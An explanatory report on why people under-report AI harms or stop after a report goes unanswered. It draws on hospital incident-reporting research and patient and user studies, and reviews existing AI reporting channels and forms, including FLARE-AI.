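# Why users stop reporting AI harms and how reporting channels can keep them

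## How AI harms are reported, and why hospitals offer a comparison

AI incident reporting means telling someone who can act on it that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has caused harm. The reporter may be a user of the system, a relative, a worker, a researcher or a bystander. The recipient may be the company that built the system, a public database or an authority. A reporting channel is the whole process of getting a report to the recipient and an answer back to the reporter, including any form. Many people who encounter a harm never report it, and others report once and never again. Hospitals have the same problem with their own staff, and health researchers have studied it for about two decades, so hospitals are an obvious place to look for explanations and remedies.

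### One report from start to finish

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she takes the blood thinner warfarin. Much later in the same long conversation, she asks what to do about a sore knee. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen without warning her that it raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. Five days later she is in an emergency department with a stomach bleed. She could report this through channels that already exist.

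Her report would have nine stages. She notices the harm, judges it worth reporting, finds a channel and files the report. The recipient acknowledges the report, sorts it, acts on it and replies to her. At the next incident, she decides whether to report again.

She could drop out at the start. A doctor may tell her that ibuprofen caused the bleed without asking where she got the idea to take it, and she may blame her own carelessness. If she does blame the chatbot, she still has to decide whether a wrong answer is something to report. OpenAI invites reports of content that may violate its terms of use or the law, and she has no easy way of knowing whether bad advice about painkillers does either.

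To report a harm from inside ChatGPT, she taps the thumbs-down under the message, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. People also use the thumbs-down to show they dislike an answer, so she could easily stop after tapping it and believe she had reported a harm. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, talked to researchers who look for faults in AI systems and found that many of them, despite having far more practice than she does, did not know which reporting options existed.

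A user who reports a harm has to decide whether to reveal her identity. If the report is anonymous, the recipient does not know, and cannot find out, who sent it. If it is confidential, the recipient knows who sent it and promises not to pass the name on. A complaint sent from her own account is not anonymous, even if the form has no box for a name, and it may expose a long private conversation about her health.

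She can now only wait, and without a receipt she cannot tell whether her report is still waiting to be read or has been lost. Reports can sit for a long time in triage, where they are sorted by urgency and by who should handle them. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how submissions that did not meet the criteria of the AI Incident Database, a public archive, built up in its review queue. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review, though that work may be separate from reading users' reports. Even if the company fixes the fault, she will not know unless someone writes to her. If she hears nothing, she will remember that when she decides whether to report the chatbot's next dangerous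 advice.

### What there is to report

What she has to report depends on what happened after the chatbot's ibuprofen answer. She took the pills and bled, so it is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm. If a pharmacist had seen the warfarin on her record and refused the sale, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If she had spotted the mistake herself and ignored the advice, the chatbot would still have a flaw, meaning any condition or behaviour that allows unsafe or unwanted effects, whether or not harm has followed.

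Organisations that collect reports draw these lines differently. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term and would accept reports of all flaws. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, separates incidents from "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database counts a near miss as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. Under the guide, a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on is normally an "issue" or a product error.

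That rule is defensible for an archive of harms, but it has a drawback for a channel meant to prevent them, because a user who catches the ibuprofen mistake has the same information as one who bleeds because of it, and has it earlier. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards for AI incidents exist, so the public also can't learn one rule and apply it everywhere.

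### The channels open to the public at the end of 2026

The channel closest to users is the one inside the product. Besides the button, OpenAI has a web form for reporting conversations and other content. OpenAI says that its Model Quality team may read a report and that the report may lead to filters, but its instructions to users don't mention a receipt or a reply. Anthropic and Google also run reporting programmes, but the ones that Longpre and colleagues examined are for security researchers reporting vulnerabilities, not for users like the patient with a stomach bleed.

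A button also helps only the person using the product. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a urologist's AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and writes it up, had made up a claim that a patient took illegal drugs. A report button in the scribe would not have helped her, because the software was the doctor's. In September the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page included her case, citing the ABC story.

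The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone and urges people to send in an event even if they are unsure whether it qualifies. Its two listed editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, resolve submissions using public documents. The submission form asks for a source's web address, author, date and full text. The editors rank first-hand social media posts last among sources, to be used when no other direct evidence exists. The woman with the stomach bleed would therefore have to publish her story, or find a journalist to do it, before the editors could record it. She could then look for it in the submission queue and, if the editors accepted it, read the finished record. Atherton has contributed 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous submitters combined. Those figures suggest that the archive grows more through an editor's own searching than through reports from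 people whom AI has harmed.

AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) runs a similar collection. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry, and later became an open, public-interest one. Its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires a real name, an email address and links to trusted coverage or research. Reports are therefore not anonymous, but AIAAIC promises to review them carefully and keep them strictly confidential. It does not promise to reply.

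The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage instead of reports submitted by people. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models then pick out those that look like AI incidents or hazards. A harm that no news outlet covers therefore cannot enter the monitor. In September 2025 the OECD was developing a way for the public to submit cases, but a year later it still described the monitor as a beta version that reads the media automatically.

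FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to save people from filing the same report with several organisations. The reporter fills in one form, downloads the completed report and chooses who should get it from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it in July as a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). FLARE-AI would accept the warfarin case without a news report. But it keeps no central store of reports, so each recipient decides whether to read and answer them.

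Governments have also begun to open reporting channels, though not always for the public. New York's attorney general has a confidential portal for people who work in AI, which Laguerre (2026) described in September in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*.

Someone who suffers a private harm that gets no publicity can therefore, in practice, report it only to the company whose product caused it or to a demonstration website.

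### What hospitals built

National reporting in England began in 2003, when the National Patient Safety Agency set up the National Reporting and Learning System for the National Health Service (NHS). *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first reporting infrastructure the NHS had. The system was voluntary and intended for learning. Staff would report what had gone wrong, and the agency would send out national safety alerts so that the same accident happened less often. Pooling reports can reveal causes that nobody in a single hospital could see. One nurse who picks up the wrong vial looks careless, but if nurses in twenty hospitals pick up the same wrong vial, the labels are probably too alike. Near misses are as useful as injuries for this purpose, because the labels are just as confusing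 when somebody notices the mistake in time.

For serious events, the hospital reporting process is long and fairly complete, with someone responsible for every stage after filing. Louch and colleagues summarise Odejimi and colleagues' study of 48 suicides among patients of one mental health trust (an NHS organisation that runs hospitals or other services). Staff there file an electronic report, and the head of investigations decides whether to investigate. The investigator, a senior clinician who did not treat the patient, reads the notes, interviews the staff and asks the patient or next of kin whether they want to take part. The investigator's report is usually ready within three months and goes to the people involved.

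The system still disappointed many of the people who ran and studied it. Within a decade critics were complaining that health services "collect too much and do too little", and the NHS has since rewritten its rules more than once, most recently in 2022. Some staff also did not report incidents. In a survey of 267 staff at five hospitals by Bovis and colleagues, which Louch and colleagues include in their review, a third had never reported an adverse incident. Some of them may have had nothing to report, so the figure does not measure under-reporting (the gap between the incidents that happen and those that people report). However, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a study of several industries from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents. Louch and colleagues found that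 staff were held back by lack of time, the nature of the task, a culture of blame and lack of feedback.

### How far the comparison goes

Most of that list could also describe a chatbot user. Nurses and users both do extra work that mainly benefits strangers, and neither sees what happens to a report after sending it. Both also know something the organisation may have no other way of learning. There is good reason to expect hospital research on what happens after a report is submitted to apply to AI harm reports too.

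The hospital comparison carries over less well where it depends on the reporter having a job. CSET distinguishes voluntary reporting, in which individuals or groups report under clear guidelines, usually to a government agency or professional body, from citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. A nurse is close to a voluntary reporter. Her employer expects her to report, and she will be back on the ward the next day. In the Bovis survey, only 36% of staff could recall any training in reporting, and 23% felt confident that they knew how the process worked, but a nurse can at least ask colleagues whether an event is worth writing up.

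A chatbot user is outside the company. Nobody has told her that she is expected to report harms, and she may not know which version of the model she was using. She may also be harmed only once, and she can leave, which makes her silence harder to interpret than a nurse's. If a nurse who used to file reports stops while working on the same ward, something has probably discouraged her. A user who never reports again may have lost faith in the channel, had no second incident, or cancelled her subscription, and these look the same to the company.

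It is also harder to tell who is responsible. A hospital usually investigates care that its own staff gave. With the AI scribe, the clinic chose the software but another company may have made it, so the patient would have to work out which of them to tell.

Patients who report harm resemble AI users more closely than hospital staff do. Like AI users, they are outside the organisation, have no training in its procedures and may suffer only one serious harm in a lifetime. But the comparison is imperfect because the hospital holds the notes and knows who treated the patient. Patients may have to return to the same doctors, which gives them a reason to keep quiet that chatbot users do not have. The evidence on patients is also limited. The survey figures above come from staff, and the review by Louch and colleagues mainly describes patients and families as people whom investigators should support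 and consult, and whose contributions the service may be overlooking.

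## Why people report once and then stop

People who notice a harm and know where to report it still have to decide whether a report is worth the trouble. Psychologists describe giving feedback as a trade-off, as Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feedback by Design*: people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefits to outweigh the cost in thought, time and social standing. For a report of harm, the trade-off fits on one line. A person reports if

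pB + D > C + R

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that her report will change something, and B is how much she would value that change. D is her sense of duty, which pushes her to report even if she expects no result. C is the effort of reporting, and R is what she expects to lose through exposure or blame.

Nobody calculates this before deciding whether to report. The inequality is useful because people stay silent for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A shorter form reduces C, but it won't persuade someone who thinks nobody reads the reports to report again.

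### How silence can end reporting

Two unanswered reports can be enough to make someone stop reporting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the woman with the stomach bleed is unsure whether reports achieve anything. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, can represent her belief. Beta(2,2) means roughly that she thinks as if she had seen two reports work and two fail, so her estimate of p is 2/4, or 0.50. Each time she hears nothing, she counts one more failure. She values a change at 10 (B), feels no duty to report (D = 0), and puts the combined burden of effort and risk at 3.5 (C + R).

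| Unanswered reports so far | Belief | p | pB | Next harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | 5.0 | Reports, since 5.0 > 3.5 |
| 1 | Beta(2,3) | 0.40 | 4.0 | Reports, since 4.0 > 3.5 |
| 2 | Beta(2,4) | 0.33 | 3.3 | Stays silent, since 3.3 < 3.5 |

She sends two reports and never sends a third. If reporting cost her 4.2 instead of 3.5, she would stop after one.

The company may have fixed both faults she reported. She lowers p anyway because she can't tell a report that led to a fix from one that nobody opened, so a company that acts on every report but never answers would lose her as quickly as one that ignores them all. Once she stops reporting, she learns nothing more about the channel, and her estimate stays at 0.33 even if the company hires twice as many people to read reports. The company could still win her back by telling her, however late, that her first report led to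 a fix. That would turn one of her two failures into a success, making her belief Beta(3,3) and bringing p back to 0.50.

How soon she gives up depends on how much experience is behind her first estimate. Someone who starts from Beta(20,20) also puts p at 0.50, but she stops only after eighteen unanswered reports. A nurse who has seen many reports lead to changes on her ward could be in that position, while someone reporting an AI harm for the first time probably isn't. Duty also keeps people reporting longer. If D is 0.5, the woman sends one more report before she stops, and if D is 3.5 or more, she never stops, whatever she believes about the company.

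The example assumes that reporting is equally burdensome each time, though a second long form may feel worse than the first. It also assumes that she has connected the harm with the chatbot. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters between a harm and a public incident database, and the first after detection is whether somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure. People who never make that connection never weigh up whether to report, so the inequality can't explain their silence.

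### What discourages hospital staff

The largest collection of reasons for not reporting comes from hospitals and other health services. In *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, Archer, Hull and colleagues (2017) searched work published from 1980 to May 2014 and brought together 110 studies from more than 20 countries, with nearly 30,000 participants. They noted each mention of a factor that discouraged reporting (a barrier), encouraged it (a facilitator) or made no difference (a negative case), and sorted the mentions into nine categories.

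| Category | Barriers | Facilitators | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of adverse consequences | 161 | 13 | 12 |
| Process and systems of reporting | 110 | 75 | 7 |
| Characteristics of the incident | 92 | 55 | 2 |
| Characteristics of the individual | 89 | 41 | 43 |
| Knowledge and skills | 84 | 36 | 15 |
| Work environment | 80 | 18 | 10 |
| Organisation | 76 | 97 | 22 |
| Team | 33 | 20 | 3 |
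| Professional ethics | 23 | 17 | 4 |
| Total | 748 | 372 | 118 |

Fear is the most common barrier, with 22% of all mentions. Many of these are of unspecified fear, and the rest include fear of lawsuits, blame and colleagues' judgement. Complaints about the reporting process are mostly about how long and complicated reporting is. The most frequently mentioned characteristic of the incident is the level of harm. Staff are less likely to report if the patient suffered little or no injury, which corresponds to a low B in the inequality. The most common facilitators are organisational, mainly feedback after a report (29 mentions) and policies of not punishing people who report (22).

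Doubt that reporting achieves anything comes up more often than these category names suggest. The most frequently mentioned single barrier is a negative attitude to reporting (53 mentions). Archer and colleagues file it under characteristics of the individual, although they say it typically rests on a belief that reports don't lead to improvements. They file lack of feedback (26 mentions), a lack of learning from reports (7), poor use of the data (7) and a poor response from managers (5) under organisation. Together these five barriers have 98 mentions, more than any category except fear and the reporting process. Nearly all of them would lower p in the inequality.

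However, a count of mentions doesn't measure how strongly a factor affects reporting. If 90 of 100 nurses tick "no time" on a questionnaire and 10 tick "I could lose my job", the nurses who lack time may still report most of what they see, while those who fear for their jobs report nothing.

Archer and colleagues' figures are even less direct evidence of behaviour, because they count mentions in articles rather than people. An article that mentions fear several times adds several to the total, and a study of 8 people can add as much as a study of 2,185. The totals also depend on what researchers chose to ask. Of the 110 studies, 72 used only questionnaires, and a questionnaire with six questions about fear and one about feedback will tend to produce more mentions of fear. Archer and colleagues accept that the most frequent factors may just be the most studied, though they still treat the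 counts as some evidence of importance. They also left out studies of attempts to increase reporting, which could have shown whether removing a barrier changes what people do.

The negative cases are only a partial check, because researchers who ask staff what stops them from reporting can't find out that something makes no difference. Still, fear doesn't always discourage reporting. It had no effect in 12 mentions and encouraged reporting in 13, perhaps because some staff who feared a lawsuit wanted their own account on record. The counts don't support dismissing people's attitudes, although Archer and colleagues conclude that individual characteristics have little impact on reporting. They presumably concluded this because that category has the most negative cases, at 43. But 12 of those concern demographics such as age and gender, and the category has twice as many barrier mentions as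 negative cases.

Fear is also the dominant theme in more recent research on nurses. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviewed 16 studies from 2019 to 2024, half of them from Iran, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Many nurses feared discipline, legal action or losing their jobs. Many also lacked basic knowledge of the reporting system. In an Ethiopian study, 43% did not know where to find an incident form or how to submit one.

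Favourable attitudes to reporting were common but did not guarantee reports. In one Indian study, 80% of nurses had a positive attitude to reporting, while in an Iranian study, 89 of the 123 nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it. Training may help, since trained nurses in the Ethiopian study were almost three times as likely to submit reports. However, hospitals may have trained the keener nurses first, which a survey can't rule out. Most of the studies also relied on nurses to remember past events and admit that they had not reported them.

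### What patients need before they give feedback

Patients are closer to AI users. De Brún, Heavey and colleagues (2016) interviewed 28 patients, aged 53 to 86, who had recently left one of four UK hospitals. They used the interviews to build a model called PReSaFe (Patients Reporting Safety Feedback), which has three conditions.

To give feedback, a patient first has to see safety as her concern. Some patients did not, because they took safety for granted or left it to the staff. One said of hospital that "you go in there to be mended". The patient must also find it easy to give feedback and not fear that staff will treat her worse for it. Several patients said long surveys put them off, and one said that once you are well "you can't be bothered". Finally, she has to believe that feedback leads to change. Most of the 28 patients thought it could, but some had complained without any clear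 result and took the lack of a reply to mean that staff had ignored them.

De Brún and colleagues suggest that a patient needs all three conditions and that each is a prerequisite for the next. In the inequality, by contrast, the terms add up, so a strong sense of duty can make up for a very low p. At least some people behave as the inequality predicts. The writers' organisation PEN America and its partner Meedan drew on interviews with nearly two dozen writers, journalists and experts for *Shouting into the Void*, a study of how people report online abuse. One writer, Jaclyn Friedman, compared reporting abuse to shouting into a void, but she still reports it because "I don't want to not report".

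The PReSaFe model may still describe most patients better than it describes her. De Brún and colleagues could not test it with their interviews and present it as a framework for others to test. All 28 interviewees had already returned a survey about their safety, so the sample leaves out those least willing to give feedback.

### What AI users and people facing online abuse say

AI users have similar doubts about whether a harm is theirs to report. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with one of the site's AI features and report it through a trial version of a feedback tool. People readily chose the thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer. For more serious problems, some looked for another way to report, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. They also doubted that they could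 judge whether something broke the law or violated someone's privacy. A form that requires users to identify a violation therefore depends on a judgement that many of them don't feel able to make.

People have the same doubt about harms that are hard to describe. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The users described harms such as unsolicited sexual content, and mostly dealt with them by limiting their own behaviour. Eom and colleagues argue that the stigma of being attached to a chatbot makes it harder for people to present their distress as a legitimate harm. A good form can help people explain a harm. In *WeAudit* (2025), a study in which users looked for harmful output from generative AI, 31 of 45 said the structure of the report form helped them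 put their thoughts into words and understand the harm.

People often fail to report harms outside AI too, such as cybercrime. In *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting*, Carr, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) surveyed 204 people in Canada. Only half considered themselves victims at first, but 91% recognised at least one incident when the researchers gave them specific examples. They had reported 31% of the incidents, often to a bank or another company involved.

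The most common reasons for not reporting closely match parts of the inequality. Victims thought the incident was not serious enough (24%), did not know where to report it (22%), or thought reporting would not help (20%). Another 19% had handled the problem themselves. Each extra point on a severity scale multiplied the odds of reporting by about 2.6. These victims often stood to benefit personally, such as by getting money back or regaining control of an account. The woman with the stomach bleed gains little from a report except the knowledge that it might protect someone else, so her B may be smaller than theirs even though her injury is worse.

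Some AI users also doubt that anyone will read what they send, though it is unclear how many. Some of the people Frik and colleagues interviewed saw the value of feedback but did not expect the product teams to read it or fix the problem. Their doubts were reasonable, since most of the feedback tools that Frik and colleagues examined across 32 AI products gave no indication of what happens to feedback after a user sends it. When participants tried the new tool, its AI-specific design made them more confident that the company would pay attention, but they had only read the promises in it and had not yet waited for a result.

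A larger survey seems at first to contradict this. In May 2023, *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, most of whom had used the feedback buttons. Among 78 who had not, the main reasons were not knowing about the option (35%) and a lack of time or interest (27%). Only one person chose the answer that feedback would not lead to improvements.

That doesn't show that users trust the company to act. Each person gave only one reason, and someone who doesn't know that a button exists has no reason to wonder who reads the feedback. None of the 78 had the experience of sending feedback through the buttons and getting no answer. Among the 152 people who had written comments to OpenAI, 24% disagreed that the company had addressed their reasons for writing, and almost half neither agreed nor disagreed. The two groups answered different questions, so the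 figures aren't directly comparable, but they are what one would expect if doubt grows after people report.

PEN America found that people who reported online abuse often did not know whether the platform had reached a decision on their report, or why. They also struggled to tell whether a message broke the rules, because they were confused about how platforms define particular kinds of abuse. One person learned that Instagram had suspended her harasser, possibly because of her report, only when she went back to the harasser's page.

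Researchers at RMIT University in Melbourne found similar gaps in the reporting screens of 28 platforms popular in Australia. According to the RMIT Digital Ethnography Research Centre's *Digital harms victims rarely report abuse and harassment* (2025), the screens hide how platforms make decisions and leave no room for people to describe what happened in their own words. The researchers partly blame such design for low reporting. Because they examined the screens and did not survey users, they could identify likely obstacles but not show which ones stop people from reporting.

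### People who never start and people who give up

Most of this evidence explains why people never report, and very little of it follows people who reported and then stopped. When researchers ask whether someone reported a particular incident, they count both groups as non-reporters and mix their reasons together. But the two groups need different remedies. Publicity and instructions may help people who have never reported, since they may not know that a form exists, but are unlikely to bring back people who have already used it. If the harm is as serious as before, those people are more likely to have stopped because of something that happened, or failed to happen, after their earlier reports.

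Hospital researchers have rarely studied those earlier reports. Of the 748 barriers that Archer and colleagues counted, only 5 concerned a person's previous reporting behaviour. A few interviews give more direct accounts. De Brún and colleagues interviewed a patient who had complained about a painful epidural. The nurse responsible lost her job, and a ward sister who used to get lifts to work from her blamed the patient and, he said, treated him badly on later stays. This experience raised R in the inequality, and he concluded that "you just don't complain anymore". Another patient's experience lowered p. She had complained several times, partly in writing and especially during her father's illness, and said "you get nowhere".

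Nurses have described the same loss of faith. Smit and Peddle's review includes a South Korean study of nine nurses, in which those who had submitted detailed near-miss reports and received no feedback or follow-up came to feel that such reports were meaningless.

For AI, the nearest evidence concerns people correcting a chatbot during a conversation rather than reporting a harm. One of the 16 people whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed stopped giving feedback if the AI "gets basic things wrong more than twice". That resembles the woman in the illustration, except that she hears nothing back and has to guess whether her report worked, while a chatbot user sees at once whether a correction did.

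Some evidence also suggests that silence doesn't put people off. Of the 152 ChatGPT users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments, 135 had received no follow-up, yet 79% of all the users surveyed said they were likely to give feedback in future. One explanation is that most of them had given only quick ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a verdict on a regenerated answer. A rating takes a second and carries almost no risk, so C and R are close to zero and even a very low p is enough to keep someone going. The survey also took place within six months of ChatGPT's release, when few people had been waiting long for a reply, and it recorded intentions rather than behaviour. Most of the feedback was about the quality of answers, and concern about social or ethical problems was the least common of the listed motives for writing a comment.

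None of these studies followed people who had reported an AI harm to see whether they reported the next one. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a proposal for combining many people's reports about one AI system, treats what would encourage people to report as a question that only a working reporting system can fully answer. Researchers have followed users this way on FixMyStreet, a British website where residents report potholes and other local faults.

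## Effort, repeated forms and reporting fatigue

Reporting fatigue is a decline in people's willingness to report, caused by repeated effort without visible results. Each report takes time to write, and someone who wants several organisations to know about a fault may have to write the same report several times. Someone who keeps encountering the same fault also has to decide each time whether to report it again, even though nothing has changed since the last report.

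Hospital researchers have timed single reports and asked thousands of staff about the effort involved. The evidence on repeated filing is much weaker, and comes mainly from what AI researchers told the designers of FLARE-AI, a single form for reporting to many organisations. Surveys have recorded what staff think about reporting the same fault again, but haven't followed them to see whether they stop reporting.

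### How long one report takes

*Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait* (Alsaleh, Alsaeed and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 208 doctors, nurses and pharmacists about what kept them from reporting medication errors. The length and complexity of the paper form put off 30.3%. Slightly more (31.3%) named a lack of feedback, and 18.8% feared punishment. The true share put off by the form may be higher, because 255 of the 470 people approached declined to take part. Some of them declined because they had no time, and they are probably also too busy to fill in an incident form.

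*Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting* (Kurihara, Watari and colleagues, 2022) found that time was also the most common complaint among 5,810 trainee doctors in Japan, 45.1% of whom named it. Doctors who had filed a report in the past year complained of it more often than those who had not (51.9% compared with 39.1%), perhaps because people learn how long a form takes by filling it in. Among those who had not reported, 28.9% did not know the procedure, compared with 5.6% of those who had.

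Reporters can spend much of their time finding the information before they reach the form. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, a study in four Swiss hospitals, timed a pharmacist who regularly reported harmful drug reactions. The pharmacist took a median of eight minutes per report, seven to read the patient's chart and collect the data and one to submit the report. Removing a few boxes from the form would save that pharmacist very little time.

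Software that collects the data can save much more time. *MIHARI project, a preceding study of MID-NET* describes an American trial called ASTER. When a doctor stopped a patient's drug, the software asked a few short questions about whether a side effect was the reason, then built a report from the patient's record. The doctor's part took 60 seconds, compared with 34 minutes for a report by fax. Of the participating doctors, 91% had not reported a single drug reaction the year before. Speed was probably not the only reason they reported during the trial, because the software also prompted them at the right moment. Every report still included the patient's height, weight and laboratory results.

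In China, doctors used to need about five minutes to fill in a 33-item card for reporting infectious diseases. After a hospital system began filling in the patient's details, 78% finished in under two minutes, according to *Construction and effectiveness evaluation of a knowledge-based infectious disease monitoring*. The comparison is rough because the five-minute figure came from an earlier study and the new timing covered only the period between clicking "report" and clicking "submit".

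### Whether easier forms bring more reports

Hospitals that made reporting easier have usually received more reports, but they changed other things at the same time. In *Speak Up For Safety*, Kanaley, Sosa and Brown (2022) describe a children's hospital in Rochester, New York, that let staff choose a form with 7 required fields instead of the usual 16. Over two years, the median number of reports a month rose 17%, from 188 to 220. The clearest rise came when the hospital added the form to its training on preventing errors, so the training may explain part of the increase.

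A hospital in Taipei had a larger rise, from 33.7 to 50.3 reports a month. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Implementation of a novel TRIZ-based model* that the hospital linked its reporting software to patients' records, so that basic details and vital signs were filled in automatically. The share of staff who found reporting time-consuming fell from 75.4% to 29.1%. But the hospital also trained staff, rewarded them for reporting, and stopped requiring a written review except after the most serious events. Before the change, 58.6% of staff had named that review as a barrier. For them, the effort of reporting included this follow-up work, which a shorter form would not have removed.

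A simple form had less success at an intensive care unit in Liverpool. In July 2002 the unit introduced a single-page form, mostly blank space for describing the incident, and kept it when the hospital brought in an electronic system with menus. Welters, Gibson and colleagues (2011), in *Major sources of critical incidents in intensive care*, found no sustained rise in reports over 90 months. Staff they surveyed had last filed a report an average of 24 weeks earlier. The form was in use from the first month of the count, so it may still have raised reporting at the outset.

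People can also keep complaining about the time reporting takes after other problems ease. *Learning in radiation oncology* compares staff surveys from before and after a cancer service adopted a new reporting system. Nearly every other barrier declined, and the share of staff who saw no barrier rose from 34% to 43%. But the share who said reporting took too long rose from 31% to 35%.

### Filing the same report in several places

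One AI flaw can affect many products, because companies build on the same models and different models can share a weakness. Zhu and colleagues estimate, without having timed anyone, that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. Over an eight-hour day, that is 40 minutes a form, five times what the Swiss pharmacist needed, although a technical flaw may well take longer to describe.

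People often report a flaw to just one company, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, which gives no figures. The inequality in the previous section would predict this. Each extra form takes about as much effort as the one before but is likely to achieve less, because a sensible reporter starts with the company most able to fix the flaw.

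Longpre and colleagues compared the forms used by 12 reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The table shows how much each system asks for and ends with FLARE-AI, the researchers' own form. The last column counts the kinds of information a form covers, such as the AI system involved, the harm done or the steps needed to reproduce the fault.

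| Form | Required fields | Fields in all | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic, security flaws | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| OECD reporting framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| Google, AI security flaws | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | 9 |
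| Mozilla's 0DIN, a reward scheme for AI flaws | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| CERT Coordination Center, Carnegie Mellon University | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The number of fields in a form is a poor measure of how many kinds of information it collects. OpenAI's security form covers 11 kinds in 7 fields, while the AI Incident Database's form covers 9 kinds in 19. OpenAI's form for harmful content, which is meant for ordinary users, covers the fewest of all.

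The forms also differ in what they accept, how they classify harm and whether the reporter can stay anonymous, so reporters can't simply paste a report written for one organisation into another's form. AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they often had to complete many forms with largely overlapping questions. Many of them did not know about some channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and even more did not know about CERT, CISA and MITRE, which coordinate responses to software flaws. Longpre and colleagues think that filling in similar forms repeatedly probably discourages reporting, but they did not measure how many reports it prevents.

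The burden of filling out repeated forms falls mostly on researchers. The woman whose chatbot recommended ibuprofen knows of one product that gave her bad advice, and she has no reason to test eleven others. Her difficulty is finding and completing a single form.

### How FLARE-AI reduces the work

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic? If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The woman with the stomach bleed would answer yes, no and no, so her report would be classed as a real-world incident.

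The form requires only six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. The form has up to 30 fields, but it shows a question only if earlier answers make it relevant, so someone reporting a harm that involved no attacker would not have to answer questions about an attacker's methods. People who don't know which model they used can choose "unknown". An early version lacked that option and forced people to guess.

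When she finishes, the form suggests recipients based on what she has written. FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable file that software can convert into each recipient's format. One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center. According to Carnegie Mellon University, its experts review a report and, if it warrants action, contact the other companies whose products may have the same flaw. Reporters then don't have to work out who else is affected, which is the part of the job they are least able to do. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already proposed a central body to pass on reports in this way.

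It is not known whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more. Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research, and neither the July launch announcement nor Carnegie Mellon's account of the project gives any figures. Their evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. The sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the team fixed, but the sessions could not show whether people who would otherwise have stayed silent would now report.

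The 49 experts also included no ordinary users, and a form that security researchers find easy may still confuse someone who has just left hospital. The experts came from AI companies, universities, safety groups, incident databases and similar organisations. Some of the academics could not tell whether the form was for the public or for specialists. The team then tried to serve both, with plain labels and definitions that appear when the cursor rests on a term.

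### Reporting a fault that never gets fixed

Someone reporting the same fault for the fifth time may see no point in it, even if the form is easy. Archer and colleagues counted 18 mentions of an incident's frequency as a barrier to reporting. Staff considered common incidents too well known to report. If everyone on a ward reasons that way, the most common faults can go unreported.

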